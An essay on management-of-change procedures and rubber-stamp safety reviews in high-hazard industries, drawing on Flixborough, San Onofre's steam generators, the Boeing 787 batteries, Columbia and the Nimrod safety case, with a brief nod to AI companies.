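# Rubber-stamp safety reviews and the independent review of change records in high-hazard industries and AI companies

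## What a change record is and who reviews it

Management of change is the procedure by which an organisation identifies, assesses, approves and records changes to a hazardous system. Chemical plants, refineries, nuclear power stations and aircraft makers all use some version of it, and AI companies face a similar task when they alter a model or its safeguards. For each change, staff open a change record, which contains a description of the change, a safety assessment, the approvals and any actions still open. The safety assessment is an analysis of what could go wrong and why the risk is acceptable. The change goes ahead after someone reviews the assessment and someone with authority signs off.

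A finished change record can look much the same even if nobody found out whether the change was safe. Something similar happened at a British chemical works before the procedure had a name.

### Flixborough, 1974

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro works at Flixborough, England, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the official Court of Inquiry's report, traces the explosion to a repair two months earlier. The plant made a raw material for nylon by passing air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid comparable with petrol, in a chain of six reactors at about 8.8 kg/cm², roughly nine times atmospheric pressure. On the evening of 27 March the fifth reactor began to leak, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack in it about six feet long. Those at a meeting that day decided to remove the reactor,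 connect the fourth to the sixth with a temporary bypass pipe, and restart the plant.

The openings were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The engineers checked that a 20-inch pipe would carry the flow and that a straight one would hold the pressure. But the bypass had to bend because each reactor stood lower than the one before it, so it was built as a "dog-leg" of three lengths welded together, with flexible bellows at both ends. Under pressure, a pipe of that shape tends to turn and push the bellows sideways, which they are not built to withstand. Nobody calculated that force or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against this arrangement without proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. One engineer sketched supports, but no one fitted them. The works engineer had left early in the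 year, Nypro had not replaced him, and no one else on site had the mechanical training and the standing to object.

The staff did test the bypass before the restart. They filled the system with nitrogen to 4 kg/cm² and looked for leaks. They found one, removed the pipe, rewelded it and put it back. They then tested at 4 and at 9 kg/cm² and found no more leaks. The safety valves would open at 11 kg/cm², or about 10.8 bar. Calculations reported in The Chemical Engineer (2024) put the likely failure of the bellows a little below that, at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. So a test at 9 kg/cm² could not show whether the bypass would hold until the valves opened. A test to the British Standard would have gone above 11 kg/cm², and the court thought it would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

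*Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states that nobody pressure-tested the installed pipework. This is correct about strength testing but a little unfair to the people who ran a leak test in good faith and found a real fault. Their test could not have revealed the fault that mattered, a property that safety researchers call probative blindness.

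The Department of Employment report clears everyone of knowingly risking the workers' lives. The people at the meeting wanted to resume production, and most of them saw the bypass as "a routine plumbing job". The court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standard as the original plant. It also recommended that, after any significant modification to a pressure system holding hazardous materials, a person whom the authorities recognise as competent should inspect the system before it goes back into use.

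Staff had also made an earlier change, though hardly anyone would have thought to call it one. They had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the reactor shell, and nitrates in the water attacked the steel and cracked it (Mundy, 2024, *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*). Mundy, a process safety engineer at bp, doubts that a form alone would have caught the problem. The review would have needed a chemist who knew the water contained nitrates and an engineer who knew what nitrates do to steel.

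### The rules and the people

In the United States the practice became law in 1992. The workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 1992), published *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* on 24 February, and the rule took effect on 26 May. It requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before any change, those procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. In Britain, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) also require procedures for planning modifications. Industry guidance from the Energy Institute, *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12*, also covers changes to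 software, organisation and personnel.

Under OSHA's rules, employers must set authorisation requirements for changes, but the clause on management of change does not say who should authorise a change, or that the authoriser should be outside the group that wants it.

The change owner is the person or group that proposes a change, carries it out or is judged by its delivery. A project manager who has promised a restart by Friday is therefore an owner, even if they never touched the design. The reviewer examines the safety assessment and can object to it. The approver has the authority to let the change go ahead and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. The regulator writes the rules and inspects the company, but need not see ordinary changes. Large changes can be an exception. Under the *Guidance on Significant Modifications* from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA),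 an operator must notify the authorities before a modification with potentially significant consequences for major accidents. OSHA also requires an audit at least every three years, but the employer arranges it, and the audit team need only include someone who knows the process.

An independent reviewer does not own the change, report to its owner or depend on its approval. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, which covers reorganisations rather than physical changes to plant, warns that people planning a change find it hard to stay objective because of enthusiasm for the plan, pressure from a parent company, tight budgets or overwork. It recommends review by independent experts from inside or outside the company.

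### One valve, from request to closure

In an invented example, a relief valve on a solvent reactor has begun to leak, and its maker has stopped selling the model. The valve opens when the pressure in the reactor passes a set point, so that the reactor does not burst. The maintenance engineer becomes the change owner when she finds a different model that has the same flanges and set pressure and that she can get this week.

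Her request should establish what the problem is and whether the change is a good way to solve it. Mundy says people often make the mistake of choosing a solution before anyone has studied the problem. A typical change request form, according to OSHA's guidance to employers, has space for the purpose and technical basis of the change, its safety implications, the drawings and procedures it affects, the approvals, and a time limit if the change is temporary. The time limit matters because, as OSHA notes, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if they aren't controlled.

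The next step is screening, which uses a few short questions to determine how much scrutiny the change gets. One question is whether it counts as a change at all. OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The new valve fits the same flanges and opens at the same pressure, but it doesn't qualify because its capacity, the amount of vapour it can pass when open, is too low. The specification calls for 12,000 kilograms an hour, and the new valve passes 9,000. *Management of Change* (Hansen and Gammel, 2008) lists adjustments to relieving capacity among the changes that need a record, so this one needs an assessment.

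How thorough an assessment should be is a matter of judgement. OSHA suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approvals from operations, maintenance and safety. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* calls for a competent person, other than the chair of the hazard study, to decide whether the change needs such a study. Screening produces a page of answers and a choice of review route. A wrong answer can let a change skip the later steps, which is roughly how the replacement steam generators at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, avoided a full licensing review.

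For the safety assessment, the engineer has to find out how much vapour the valve must pass in the worst case. Plants under the OSHA rule must keep the design basis of their relief systems on file, so she looks it up. The figure on file is 8,500 kilograms an hour, calculated when the plant was new for the case where the cooling fails and the heater stays on. That figure is out of date, because the plant fitted a larger heater six years ago and the worst case is now 10,500. The new valve passes 9,000, which is too little, but it seems big enough to the engineer, who compares it with the old figure. She copies every number correctly and attaches the calculation, the manufacturer's data sheet, a marked-up drawing and an action to update the spare-parts list.

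(For a whole plant or aircraft the corresponding document is a safety case: a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessment of a single change usually leans on that larger argument, and it inherits whatever has gone out of date there.)

During review, someone else should find the heater by asking where the 8,500 came from. Mundy wants a review team with mixed specialisms, plant experience and enough independence from whoever proposed the change. The review adds comments, the engineer's replies and a signature to the change record. Approval is a separate step, in which a manager decides whether the company will accept the remaining risk. Mundy would match the manager's seniority to the size of that risk. HSE wants competent senior staff to authorise the change, and only after a technical investigation. Approval adds another signature to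 the record, perhaps with conditions.

After the fitters install the valve, someone inspects it before the reactor restarts. OSHA requires a pre-startup safety review when a modification is significant enough to change the recorded information about the process, such as a new relief capacity. The reviewer must confirm that the equipment matches the design specification, that adequate procedures are in place and that the operators have been trained. The result is a signed checklist. The reviewer would catch a valve of the wrong model, but would pass an undersized valve that matches the approved drawing, because the inspection only compares the valve with the drawing.

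At closure, someone updates the drawings and the spares list, confirms that every action is done, and closes the file. Hansen and Gammel say companies often overlook the tracking of actions. *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018), a consultant's account of audits at several plants, reports the same weakness. Closure is more important than it sounds, since the supports that nobody fitted at Flixborough were, in effect, an open action.

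### What a signature can mean

The valve's record now carries several signatures. A signature can mean that every box on the form is filled in, that the staff followed the procedure (the assessment came before the installation, and the right departments signed in the right order), or that the change is safe. In the invented case, the form is complete and everyone followed the procedure, but the change is unsafe because the valve is too small.

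An auditor can check the boxes and the order of the dates from the office, but would have to inspect the heater to learn about the valve. Hansen and Gammel sum up OSHA's attitude to paperwork as "if no written records were made, it never happened". That is a sensible rule for an inspector, but a written record doesn't prove that something happened. Adding signatories doesn't obviously help either. Laughland met staff who saw the multiple signatures as bureaucracy, and he suggests that companies may have added signatories to make up for lost expertise. If each signatory confirms only that the form is complete, extra signatures provide no information about the valve's capacity.

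The paperwork still matters, because many plants have failed at a more basic level. Laughland reports that US inspectors cited refineries 92 times over management of change between 2007 and 2011, and 39 of those citations were for not having a system or not using it. He also describes a search of 891 reports in a European accident database that found only four explicitly tied to management of change. In all four, nobody had used the procedure. Laughland finds that total implausibly low and blames poor reporting. Another reason might be that investigators can spot a missing record more easily than one with no real review behind it, which looks like compliance.

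A rubber-stamp review is one that would have approved the change whether or not it was safe. The review of the 9,000 valve was a rubber stamp if it would have come out the same for a valve that passes 13,000, given the same record. It would have been a rubber stamp even if the valve had happened to be big enough. The length of the review doesn't matter, because a reviewer can spend two days on the file, ask for a clearer drawing and still approve a valve of any size, while another can ask about the heater and stop the job in ten minutes. Motives don't matter either; the people who tested the bypass at Flixborough, for example, wanted it to hold.

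In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed changes, 100 are unsafe. If the reviewer approves everything, 10% of the approved changes are unsafe, the same share as before the review. If the reviewer instead stops 80 of the 100 unsafe changes and wrongly stops 45 of the 900 safe ones, 875 changes go ahead, of which 20, or about 2.3%, are unsafe. The share falls only because the reviewer approves safe changes at a higher rate than unsafe ones. If the two rates are the same, approval gives no information about whether a change is safe, even when the file looks careful.

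Under this definition, a review can be a rubber stamp for one danger and a real test for another, as the leak test was. Nobody can tell from a single approved record whether the review was a rubber stamp, because that depends on what the reviewer would have done with a different valve.

It is also unclear how much independence would have helped at Flixborough. The Department of Employment report concludes that a qualified works engineer with enough authority would have refused to restart until someone had inspected the other reactors and explained the crack. The court believed, but could not be certain, that the delay would probably have given people time to notice some of the problems with the bypass. An engineer named Hughes, whom Nypro's staff were free to call for advice, testified that he would have insisted on the same thing if asked. But the works engineer would have been a Nypro employee,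 and Hughes worked for a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, which owned 45% of Nypro. Both would have understood the engineering and been in a position to object. So there are two questions to answer: what an approval proves about a change, and what a reviewer who does not own the change adds to that approval.

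## How screening lets a change avoid full review

Reviewers can only question changes that reach them. The organisation that owns a change usually decides whether it reaches a reviewer, because its own staff answer the screening questions. If every answer is "no", the change goes ahead with a page of answers instead of a full assessment. A mistake in screening is harder to recover from than a mistake in a full assessment, which at least one other person is supposed to read.

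### The American nuclear rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor based partly on a safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and analyses the accidents it has to withstand. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which later changes to the plant need the NRC's permission, granted as a licence amendment. *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), an inquiry by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes the steps in this process.

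Staff at the plant first decide whether the rule applies. It covers any modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Then they screen the change by asking whether the effect could be adverse. If they think not, they screen the change out and can go ahead. If they think it could be, they write an evaluation against eight criteria. The owner must apply for an amendment if the change alters the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or if it would:

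1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis report already covers;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
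6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report describes.

All eight measure the change against the safety analysis report, so they work only as well as that report describes the plant.

Plant staff answer these questions too. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy body, wrote the guidance they follow, and the NRC endorsed it. At San Onofre, a board reviewed the evaluations for adequacy, but it reported to plant management and so was not independent. When no criterion applies, the owner keeps the written evaluation and sends the NRC a short summary within two years. The rule does not require staff to record why they screened a change out.

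Owners carry out about 475 screenings and about five evaluations per reactor each year. If every evaluation begins as a screening, roughly 99 in 100 screened changes don't go on to an evaluation.

### Replacement in kind

The American chemical rule, OSHA 1910.119(l), has a simpler filter. It exempts replacements in kind and sends every other change through the employer's procedure. It has no criteria for referring a change to the regulator for approval. The employer's own staff can decide what counts as "in kind" and approve the changes that don't. The nuclear rule also leaves the first decision to the owner, but it bars the owner from approving some changes alone.

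Nuclear plants use a stricter test for sameness. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), a report by three senior NRC officials, describes a "like-for-like" replacement as an identical part from the same vendor, with the same design, materials and manufacturing process. Installing one counts as maintenance and does not fall under 10 CFR 50.59. A part that is merely similar needs an equivalency evaluation, and may then be screened out if it does not affect the plant's design functions.

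The relief valve in the earlier invented example came from a different model line, so a nuclear plant could not call it like-for-like. Under OSHA's definition, whether it qualifies depends on what the specification lists. If the specification had listed only the flanges and the set pressure, the undersized valve would have met it, and the engineer could have fitted the valve without opening a change record.

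### San Onofre

The San Onofre nuclear plant, near San Clemente, California, had two steam generators in each of Units 2 and 3. These were heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. Hot water from the reactor passed through thousands of tubes and boiled the water around them, and the tubes kept radioactive water out of the steam. The original generators were wearing out, and in September 2004 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries won the contract to build new ones for the owner, Southern California Edison. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million.

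In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would make the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59. The new generators were as tall and as wide as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy and redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating. They also weighed nearly 24 tons more.

The contract seems to have decided the evaluation's result in advance. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that later petitioned the NRC, quoted a specification requiring the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation showing that Edison could install the generators without the NRC's prior approval. Dean does not dispute the quotation in *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, the NRC's October 2015 answer to the petition. He replies that owners may design a change so that it needs no amendment, because a change that stays within the criteria keeps the public adequately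 protected, and the NRC inspects plants either way. This is reasonable if the criteria identify the dangerous changes, but a supplier that has agreed to justify a conclusion is unlikely to find that it is false.

Edison's staff described the differences between the old and new generators, answered five screening questions and decided that three matters needed evaluation. All three were methods of calculation. One, for example, was a stress analysis that had used a program called ANSYS and now used one called ABAQUS. In the evaluation, staff marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth. The extra tubes and the new bars therefore never faced the criteria about accidents and malfunctions. (Edison did apply for amendments to the technical specifications on tube inspection and containment pressure, which the NRC approved in June 2009, a year after the request.)

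Three NRC inspectors visited between 24 August and 4 September 2009, just before installation began. They reviewed 35 items, including the steam generator package. The inspector assigned to the package recalled spending two or three days on it. It was about his second inspection of this kind, and he told the Inspector General's office that he had gone into it right out of college. Another team member had not finished qualifying. The inspectors reported no significant findings, and a later NRC report on the replacement relied partly on theirs.

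On 31 January 2012, less than a year after Edison finished installing the new generators at Unit 3, a tube there began to leak and operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that a member of the public received a dose of about 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. But more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had rubbed against each other, and eight of them failed pressure tests. Mitsubishi had miscalculated the flow of steam and water around the tubes in its models. The margin against fluid-elastic instability, a self-reinforcing vibration, was much smaller than the designers thought, and the bars did not hold the tubes in the direction they shook.

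Edison proposed running Unit 2 at 70% power, then announced on 7 June 2013 that it would permanently close both units. Its letter to the NRC did not include a reason. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design.

### Did Edison need an amendment?

The NRC Office of the Inspector General compared Edison's screening with the safety analysis report and found at least 14 changed calculation methods that the screening did not list. Two NRC specialists reviewed the package at the office's request and found unsupported claims, such as that the new materials were "a vast improvement". One said that in 2009 he would have told Edison its documentation was inadequate, but he couldn't tell whether the company had needed an amendment.

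The NRC's reactor office also couldn't tell whether the 14 changes belonged in the screening, because it lacked the information. It pointed out that the rule does not require owners to document a screening. The Inspector General's office concluded there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right in 2009 to accept Edison's answer.

The calculation that failed was not among those listed. A senior inspector on the team that investigated the leak checked whether Edison had changed its method of modelling the flow, since that might have triggered the eighth criterion, which covers modelling methods. The safety analysis report (FSAR) did not describe the original method. "If the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it," he told the Inspector General's office. Dapas and colleagues say the description was thin because vendors generally treat their design criteria as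 proprietary. The criterion therefore did not apply to the most important model because of a gap in a licensing document, even though that gap had no bearing on whether the tubes would shake.

NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison should have applied for an amendment. A former deputy head of the regional office believed, with hindsight, that it should have, because the flow conditions and weak tube support more than minimally increased the likelihood of a malfunction. Dean decided that no amendment was required, and the 2015 lessons-learned report contains the same conclusion. But Dean signed both the decision and the report, and his co-signatory, Dapas, by then headed the region whose inspectors had passed the package. Both had studied the case closely, but their report is not an independent second opinion.

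Edison maintained throughout that it had followed the rule. Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report* says the company cited the 2012 inspectors' conclusion that it had reviewed the major design changes properly. Edison also argued that moving from ANSYS to ABAQUS only revised an existing method. The inspectors disagreed and recorded a minor violation, but decided that the switch needed no amendment because the NRC had accepted ABAQUS in "similar applications", although the rule's wording is "intended application". The inspector who documented the decision conceded to the Inspector General's office that his plan was "probably flawed", but Dean later wrote that Edison had shown approval for the intended use.

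Dapas and colleagues rightly insist that much of this dispute is about paperwork that did not cause the leak. They argue that 10 CFR 50.59 was never a check on design. Engineers are supposed to establish that a change is safe before they start the screening, under a separate requirement that someone other than the original designer verify the design. But that means any mistake in the design carries over into the screening. If Edison's staff believed Mitsubishi's model, they could answer every question honestly and still let a bad design through. A former head of the regional office said of an owner's evaluation, "if they say the right things, it will pass 50.59."

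### Would an amendment have exposed the flaw?

Edison's design allowed a void fraction (the share of steam by volume in the mixture around the tubes) of 95%, while no other plant exceeded 90%. The same former regional head thought an NRC reviewer would have noticed the outlier and asked about it. His former deputy said the NRC would never have approved the design.

The deputy's successor doubted that a review would have caught the problem. He thought that when an applicant explains its model and reports a value, the NRC may accept the value without finding an error in the model. The acting head of the reactor office also thought a review would have missed the problem.

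These views conflict less than they seem to, because a reviewer could have asked why one plant's figure was so far from everyone else's without finding the coding error. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have asked and then refused to accept a confident answer. One piece of evidence that outside work could reveal the fault came after the leak, when an NRC researcher ran his own model of the flow and found inconsistencies with Edison's. He already knew that something had gone wrong, which must have helped, and an ordinary amendment review might not have included a new calculation.

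### Other ways past the screen

Screening usually considers one change at a time, so it can miss two changes that are harmless alone but dangerous together. In the valve example, the old valve could handle the larger heater and the new valve could handle the old heater, but the new valve is too small for the larger heater. Each change looks safe if the screener assesses it against the plant as it was before the other. A company can also split a change on purpose to avoid a full assessment. If its procedure requires one for any increase in throughput above 5%, three successive increases of 4% need none, though together they raise throughput by about 12.5%. A screener would catch this only by adding up the changes since the last full assessment.

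Technical terms cause trouble when people use them because they sound reassuring. Industry and press accounts wrongly called the San Onofre generators "like-for-like". Edison did not treat them that way. Dapas and colleagues note that it carried out the screening and evaluation that a non-identical replacement needs, so the label did not let this change skip those steps. On a smaller job, where one person fills in the form, the same loose use of the term could prevent the review from starting.

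The screening answers for a temporary change can be correct when they are given and wrong later. Suppose a temporary pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any month, and a manager accepts that risk for one month. If the pipe stays for two years, the chance that it fails at some point is about 2.4%. Leaving the pipe in place past its time limit involves no new change, so nothing prompts a new screening unless someone is tracking the date.

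### The case for screening

American nuclear plants produce about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. If they all went to the NRC for full approval, its staff would spend most of their time on changes that don't matter, and would probably get used to approving them. An important change could then get through as easily as it does in a poor screening. Dapas and colleagues say the criteria exist to direct the NRC's attention to changes of regulatory or safety significance, and that extra inspection hours would require more money or have to come from other inspections.

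The defenders also have some evidence. The Inspector General counted 65 plants with steam generators, of which 53 had replaced them under 10 CFR 50.59 since 1989 and six had replaced them after a license amendment. NRC managers said San Onofre was the first to cause this kind of trouble. A former head of the reactor office said a 12-year review of inspections had found 138 problems, none particularly significant for safety. The inspection results are weaker evidence, because inspectors see only a small sample of changes, and at San Onofre they reviewed the package in question and made no finding. Another senior official thought the low number of problems might mean that inspectors needed better training.

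A plant can keep screening small changes and still send some kinds of equipment straight to full review. The former regional head wanted this for major components of the reactor's cooling system, and his deputy counted only 12 more units that might replace their steam generators, so the extra work would have been modest. The NRC staff declined. In their report, they treated the rule's threshold as independent of a change's size or complexity, and the NRC (2015) told the public that the process was appropriate for replacing large components. The agency did plan more training and considered having technical experts inspect major modifications before operation. For a few very large, hard-to-reverse changes, the case for automatic review seems stronger than the case against it, even if nobody can show that it would have saved San Onofre.

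### The 2026 proposals

The NRC is now rewriting its regulations under an executive order of May 2025, and it issued a proposal on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the chairman hoped to put a final version to the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, the proposal would change 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways. Owners could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also adopt some new calculation methods that now need NRC review, if they run an acceptable programme for checking their methods and the uncertainty in the results.

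Neither change was in force by October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a rule on test data from government reactors as the first major reactor rule completed under the order. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that another rule, published on 3 November, puts contested licence amendments on a hearing track that usually runs for 12 months. That rule only affects changes whose owners have already decided to apply for an amendment.

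The proposal on methods would loosen the eighth criterion, the only one that Edison's staff treated as applicable. A good checking programme might still improve safety more than the present wording does, because it would test whether a model predicts what happens in the plant, and Mitsubishi's model did not. The plant's owner would run the programme, so its value would depend on how closely people outside the company examined it.

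## How a templated assessment passes without testing safety

Even when a change goes to full review, people can approve it without finding out whether it is safe. At Flixborough, staff tested the bypass at a pressure too low to expose its weakness, and Edison's file at San Onofre contained confident but unsupported claims. The test and the file both gave people unjustified confidence.

### Probative blindness

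In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) set out to describe this effect separately from other failures that precede an accident. They say a safety activity shows probative blindness if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies to one test or analysis, done by particular people on a particular occasion, so the same technique may work well elsewhere.

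Rae and Alexander call a safety activity blind if someone carries it out, someone intends or believes that it will give new information about safety, and the decision-makers believe the same things afterward as they did before. A good test of a safe plant also leaves everyone thinking that the plant is safe, but a blind activity is unable to change anyone's mind. Whether an activity is blind therefore depends, as with a rubber-stamp review, on what would have happened if the danger had been there.

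An inspector who signs for a test he never ran has committed fraud. Probative blindness doesn't apply, because no test took place. A test that someone did run is harder to classify, because investigators often can't tell from people's actions whether they sincerely misread the danger or understood it and carried on. Rae and Alexander assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, so their cases can't prove that nobody cheated. They count plain error as one cause of probative blindness, but exclude cases where an activity revealed the danger and managers failed to act on it.

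They went through the official reports on four accidents or groups of accidents, listed the safety activities that came before each, and discarded those with another explanation. One case is the Boeing 787. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Japan Air Lines aircraft, and nine days later another failed in flight on an All Nippon Airways one. Both times a cell short-circuited and the heat spread to neighbouring cells. The battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had studied this danger in 2006 by driving a steel nail through a cell and concluded that the heat would not spread. It documented only one such test, on a development unit that was cooler than the battery's maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the subsystem around the battery, used GS Yuasa's conclusion in its risk figures. Boeing used Thales's figures, and the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed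 Boeing's analysis without finding the problem. GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for debris and wrinkles, but the resolution was too coarse to show either.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. NASA had reviewed the shedding of foam several times and been reassured each time. A report for the previous shuttle flight gave a 99% chance that no foam would come off the area in question. The report left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated the chance of losing that piece at 10%.

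Officials planning an Australian government scheme to insulate homes discussed the training and safety of installers early on. They then held risk workshops, hired consultants and produced a risk register that left the subject out. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010. The consultants later testified that they had only run the process and that the department had supplied the expertise, but the department thought it had hired experts.

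Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness:

- people already believe strongly that the system is safe;
- their aim has shifted from safety to compliance;
- they count finding no problems as success;
- managers want certainty and an end to the matter;
- the analysts lack the skill, information or resources to do the work properly;
- the analysts have little contact with the people who design or run the system;
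- there is no time, money or goodwill to fix whatever they find.

Rae and Alexander offer these as hypotheses, which seems right because all four cases ended badly and they weren't compared with projects where an analysis worked. They also think the conditions exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems, so finding one of these conditions doesn't show that a particular assessment is worthless.

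### How much an approval should change your mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence that an approval justifies. The chance that an approved change is safe is

(share of changes that are safe × approval rate for safe changes) ÷ (share of changes that go through, safe and unsafe together).

Suppose that 90% of changes are safe, and that a reviewer approves 99% of the safe ones and 95% of the unsafe ones. The chance that an approved change is safe is then 0.891 ÷ (0.891 + 0.095), or 90.4%, compared with 90% before the review. If the reviewer approves only 30% of the unsafe changes, that chance rises to 0.891 ÷ (0.891 + 0.030), or 96.7%.

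Overall approval rates don't show how often each reviewer approves unsafe changes, which is the figure that matters. The first reviewer approves 98.6% of all changes and the second approves 92.1%. A manager who knows only those totals might conclude that the second reviewer was fussier or had worse changes to review.

Suppose the manager reads the first reviewer's signature and feels 99% sure that the change is safe. That confidence would be justified only if the reviewer let through no more than 9% of unsafe changes. The manager's confidence is more than eight percentage points too high, which is the kind of gap Rae and Alexander mean by "disproportionate".

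A good test can lose its value if people repeat it until it passes. On 20 April 2010 the crew of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested the cement in a well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure should have stayed low if the cement was sound, but it rose in each of three tests. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which the fluid around the pipe supposedly squeezed it, then ran a different test through a smaller pipe and accepted the result. The well blew out, and 11 people died.

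In the illustrative figures, the better reviewer misses 30% of unsafe changes. If the change owner can submit the same change three times and keep the first approval, and the three attempts are independent, an unsafe change gets through about 66% of the time. The justified confidence that an approved change is safe then falls from 96.7% to 93.2%, even though each review is as strict as before.

### What templates do well and badly

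Writing every assessment from scratch would be a mistake, because a standard list of hazards can remind a tired engineer of something obvious. Assessments with the same layout are also easier to compare, so an outlier like the void fraction at San Onofre is more likely to be noticed. A template can also preserve lessons from past mistakes. A company that has made a mistake by relying on an old relief calculation can add a field for the date of the calculation and any equipment changed since. In the invented valve case, that field would probably have led the engineer to notice the larger heater.

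Researchers have also tried to make whole safety arguments reusable. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, describes "patterns", which are argument structures that worked once and others can reuse. Published patterns cover car electronics and machine learning, among other things, but few organisations have reported reusing anyone else's.

A templated assessment uses standard or copied text that nobody has fitted to the change at hand. A generic hazard list covers problems common to most relief valves, such as corrosion or a wrong set pressure, but it does not include the heater in the example. Even if the list included "insufficient capacity", the engineer would have ticked "adequate" because she was relying on the out-of-date figure.

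Copied text may also be out of date. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod aircraft, found many examples. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls that military safety cases for old aircraft were often "archaeological exercises" in decades-old design papers. They described the aircraft as designed and left out how it had aged.

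The order in which someone writes a safety argument can also bias it. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, puts the claim that the system is safe in a box at the top, with supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. An author can use such a diagram to find claims that have no support. But an author who fills in the top box first will tend to look for evidence that supports it, and a basic diagram has no obvious place for evidence against it. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave cites, warned about boxes claiming that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated. Such a box refers to a hazard log, where the actual status of the hazards is often less clear-cut.

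Length makes gaps harder to find. Haddon-Cave thought that consultants often padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor", and that trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. If one page of a 400-page file contains a wrong number, a reviewer who has time to read 40 pages closely and picks them at random has a one in ten chance of reading that page. In a 40-page file, the reviewer would read the page but might still miss the error.

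Templates make it easy to produce the same file for an unsafe change as for a safe one. If the files match, even a conscientious reviewer who works only from the file has to approve both changes or reject both.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed the safety case as well as the aircraft. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

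Three changes had created the danger. The manufacturers fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, which gave the Ministry of Defence (MOD) a chance to look at all three together.

BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturers, did the first two phases of the work. The MOD's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The job took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

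BAE's staff listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, a fire started by the hot-air duct, as H73. But they left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was both, so the two shares overlap. The executive summary accuses BAE of giving the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and of deliberately not disclosing how many hazards it had left open. Haddon-Cave later recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

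The MOD's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and had not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Their signature was a rubber stamp, because someone who hasn't read a report will approve it whether or not the aircraft is safe.

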